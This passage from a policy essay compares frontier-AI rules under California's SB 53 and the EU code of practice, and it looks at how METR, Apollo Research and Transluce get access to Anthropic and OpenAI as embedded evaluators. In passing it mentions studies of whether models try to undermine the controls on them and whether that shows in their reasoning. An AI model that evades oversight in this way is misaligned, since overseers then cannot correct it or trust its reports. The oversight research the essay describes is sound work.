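California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

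The statute lists the topics that a framework must cover but leaves the content to the developer. For example, a developer must state in its framework what level of capability could pose a catastrophic risk, but it chooses the level itself.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar structure. It is a voluntary way to comply with compulsory duties in the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models write a safety framework, assess systemic risks before release, and send reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Most of the leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still meet the duties and show how they do so. The office's full enforcement role began in August 2026, a date that ComplexDiscovery noted the amendments did not change.

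Little is publicly known about how well companies comply with either regime, partly because both are new and partly because companies send much of the evidence to officials rather than the public. California's emergency services office receives summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and the AI Office receives the reports on individual models. California is due to begin publishing anonymised summaries of safety incidents in 2027.

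A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, although publishing the frameworks does let outsiders compare companies' promises. Suppose one developer commits to delay any model that helps testers complete a specified cyberattack in more than 5% of attempts, and another commits to "appropriate safeguards". If each releases a model that helps testers succeed in 8% of attempts, the first has clearly broken its framework and could be fined up to $1 million. The second can argue that its safeguards were appropriate. The EU code reduces this problem by asking signatories to define measurable levels of risk, although they still choose the levels.

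A fine of $1 million would also mean little to a company with annual revenue in the tens of billions. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $900 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion, so the AI Office has a much more serious threat if it is willing to use it.

Some evidence about the quality of companies' self-assessments comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In October 2026 it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, describes the review. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR agreed, but thought this was mainly due to the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. It doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high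 risk.

METR also saw material that Anthropic had removed from the public version, including examples of worrying behaviour and of how the company's monitoring had responded. This made METR think that some risks were higher, and the monitoring weaker, than the public report suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the removed items.

A company can therefore publish a detailed report, reach a conclusion that an expert accepts, and still leave readers too confident. The main cause in this case was missing information. More detailed rules might help if they specified what a company must disclose, but merely requiring a longer report would not.

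Outside review can also improve a report. METR (2026) examined another section of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research. In May, METR said it expected Anthropic to change the public version, and its updated review anticipated those changes. This is evidence that Anthropic listened to METR, though improving a report does not necessarily make the model safer.

### Six outsiders at Anthropic

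Schuett and colleagues recommended broad principles for frontier AI, provided that regulators and third parties closely supervised how developers followed them. SB 53 does not require an outside audit. The EU code asks for external evaluation in some circumstances, with exceptions. In autumn 2026, two companies voluntarily went further.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious people or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged material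 and the architecture of the models.

Anthropic divides evaluators into three tiers, according to 春夏冬. In the lowest tier, the company decides what to share, and evaluators need its approval to publish. In the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, but the company can demand the removal of certain kinds of information. METR is in the top tier, where evaluators have similar publication rights and much deeper access. The company's other evaluators are at earlier stages with more limited rights.

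EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but it decides what falls within them, and it could interpret a category such as "confidential intellectual property" broadly. METR's main protection is that it can publicly describe the access it received and disagree with the redactions.

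METR's large assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published three weeks later, shows how this kind of arrangement can work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

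METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

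Readers can therefore learn what METR thinks but cannot check most of its reasons. This is better than having only the company's opinion, since METR saw the evidence itself and took no payment from Anthropic. However, METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert's opinion would be most valuable in such cases, but nobody outside the two organisations can give one.

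### OpenAI's narrower pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organisation has a different task. For example, METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) divides this into four questions: whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. An assurance case would similarly break down the claim that a model is safe to use internally.

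Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the limits on its six-week pilot, which was due to start in early December. Transluce's staff can examine a few models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves each assessor and decides on requests for further access. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
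|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk teams | Agreed models, records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
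| What the assessor can still say | What access it had, and whether it agrees with the redactions | How the restrictions limit its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. AI companies usually have stronger models than those they have released, and their employees may use these models for months. If Transluce found a problem in one of them, it could tell OpenAI and the board committee that oversees safety, which will receive the complete report, but it could not tell the public.

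Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer says that the team skipped a test, Apollo would need to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. OpenAI could refuse, though Apollo could then report the refusal. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it could also suppress true information that nobody wrote down, which Kim and colleagues' interviews showed can be the most important kind.

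Critics think OpenAI promised more access than it has given. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

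The disagreement over publication began earlier. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October, from anonymous sources, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, despite publicly supporting the evaluators' editorial independence. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors, which is a reasonable fear since METR works with both. But a person who knew about past dealings with the companies said that commercially valuable information often overlaps with the information needed to judge a model's risks. For instance, a company's training methods may be both its most valuable secret and the best clue to why a model misbehaves.

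### Who pays, and who can refuse

METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot either. Refusing payment removes the incentive that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat before the reforms, but an assessor that hopes for deeper access next year may still be lenient to avoid embarrassing the company that grants it.

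Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company said pooled or government funding would be better, though no such fund existed. Anthropic set a target of 15 December 2026 for proposing how governments could support evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may still make the models safer, but it is weaker evidence for anyone outside the company.

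None of these companies has to accept an assessor. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. A developer can give one evaluator generous access and refuse another, and it can presumably end the arrangement if the findings become too uncomfortable. METR has assessed models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, but this is much harder when a developer keeps its model on its own servers, and impossible for models it uses only internally.

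The restrictions on publication exist mainly because no law gives assessors access. A statute could specify which categories of information a company may withhold, have an independent official settle disputes, and require the company to give a second assessor the unredacted evidence. These fairly detailed rules about access could operate alongside a broad principle about safety.

### Why the three records are hard to compare

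New York's law is the most detailed of the three, and its documented record is the worst. But it has also been examined the most, so this does not show that detailed rules work badly. The law has been in force the longest, and the State Comptroller investigated it. Nobody has yet been able to inspect compliance with the EU's high-risk requirements, and much of the evidence about frontier developers is secret.

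The regimes also deal with different problems. Thousands of New York employers make hiring decisions every day, and a researcher with the right data could count how many people from each group they reject. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and the laws covering them are meant to prevent catastrophes so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence that the laws work.

Legislators are more likely to write a precise rule when they can easily measure the harm, and to let companies write their own rules when they understand the technology poorly. Any difference in results could therefore come from the problem being regulated rather than the form of the law. Enforcement also varies. A small city agency relied partly on complaints from applicants who did not know about the tools, whereas the FCA can demand data from any firm it supervises.

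Researchers could get cleaner evidence from cases where only one of these things changes. If the DCWP improves its enforcement while the law stays the same, for example, they could recheck the 391 employers. A rise from 18 published audits to 40 would be too large to attribute to chance, but it could happen because more employers had adopted AI, so researchers would also have to ask the employers whether they use automated tools.

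From December 2027, researchers could follow a hiring tool that one vendor sells in both New York and the EU, and see which law led the vendor to find and fix more problems. The vendor would probably make one product for both markets, so researchers would need its dated records to tell which requirement prompted each change. For frontier models, they could compare access terms at Anthropic and OpenAI under the same assessor, because METR has worked at both. If METR asked both companies the same questions, it could report how many it was able to answer under each company's terms and how much of the evidence it could publish.
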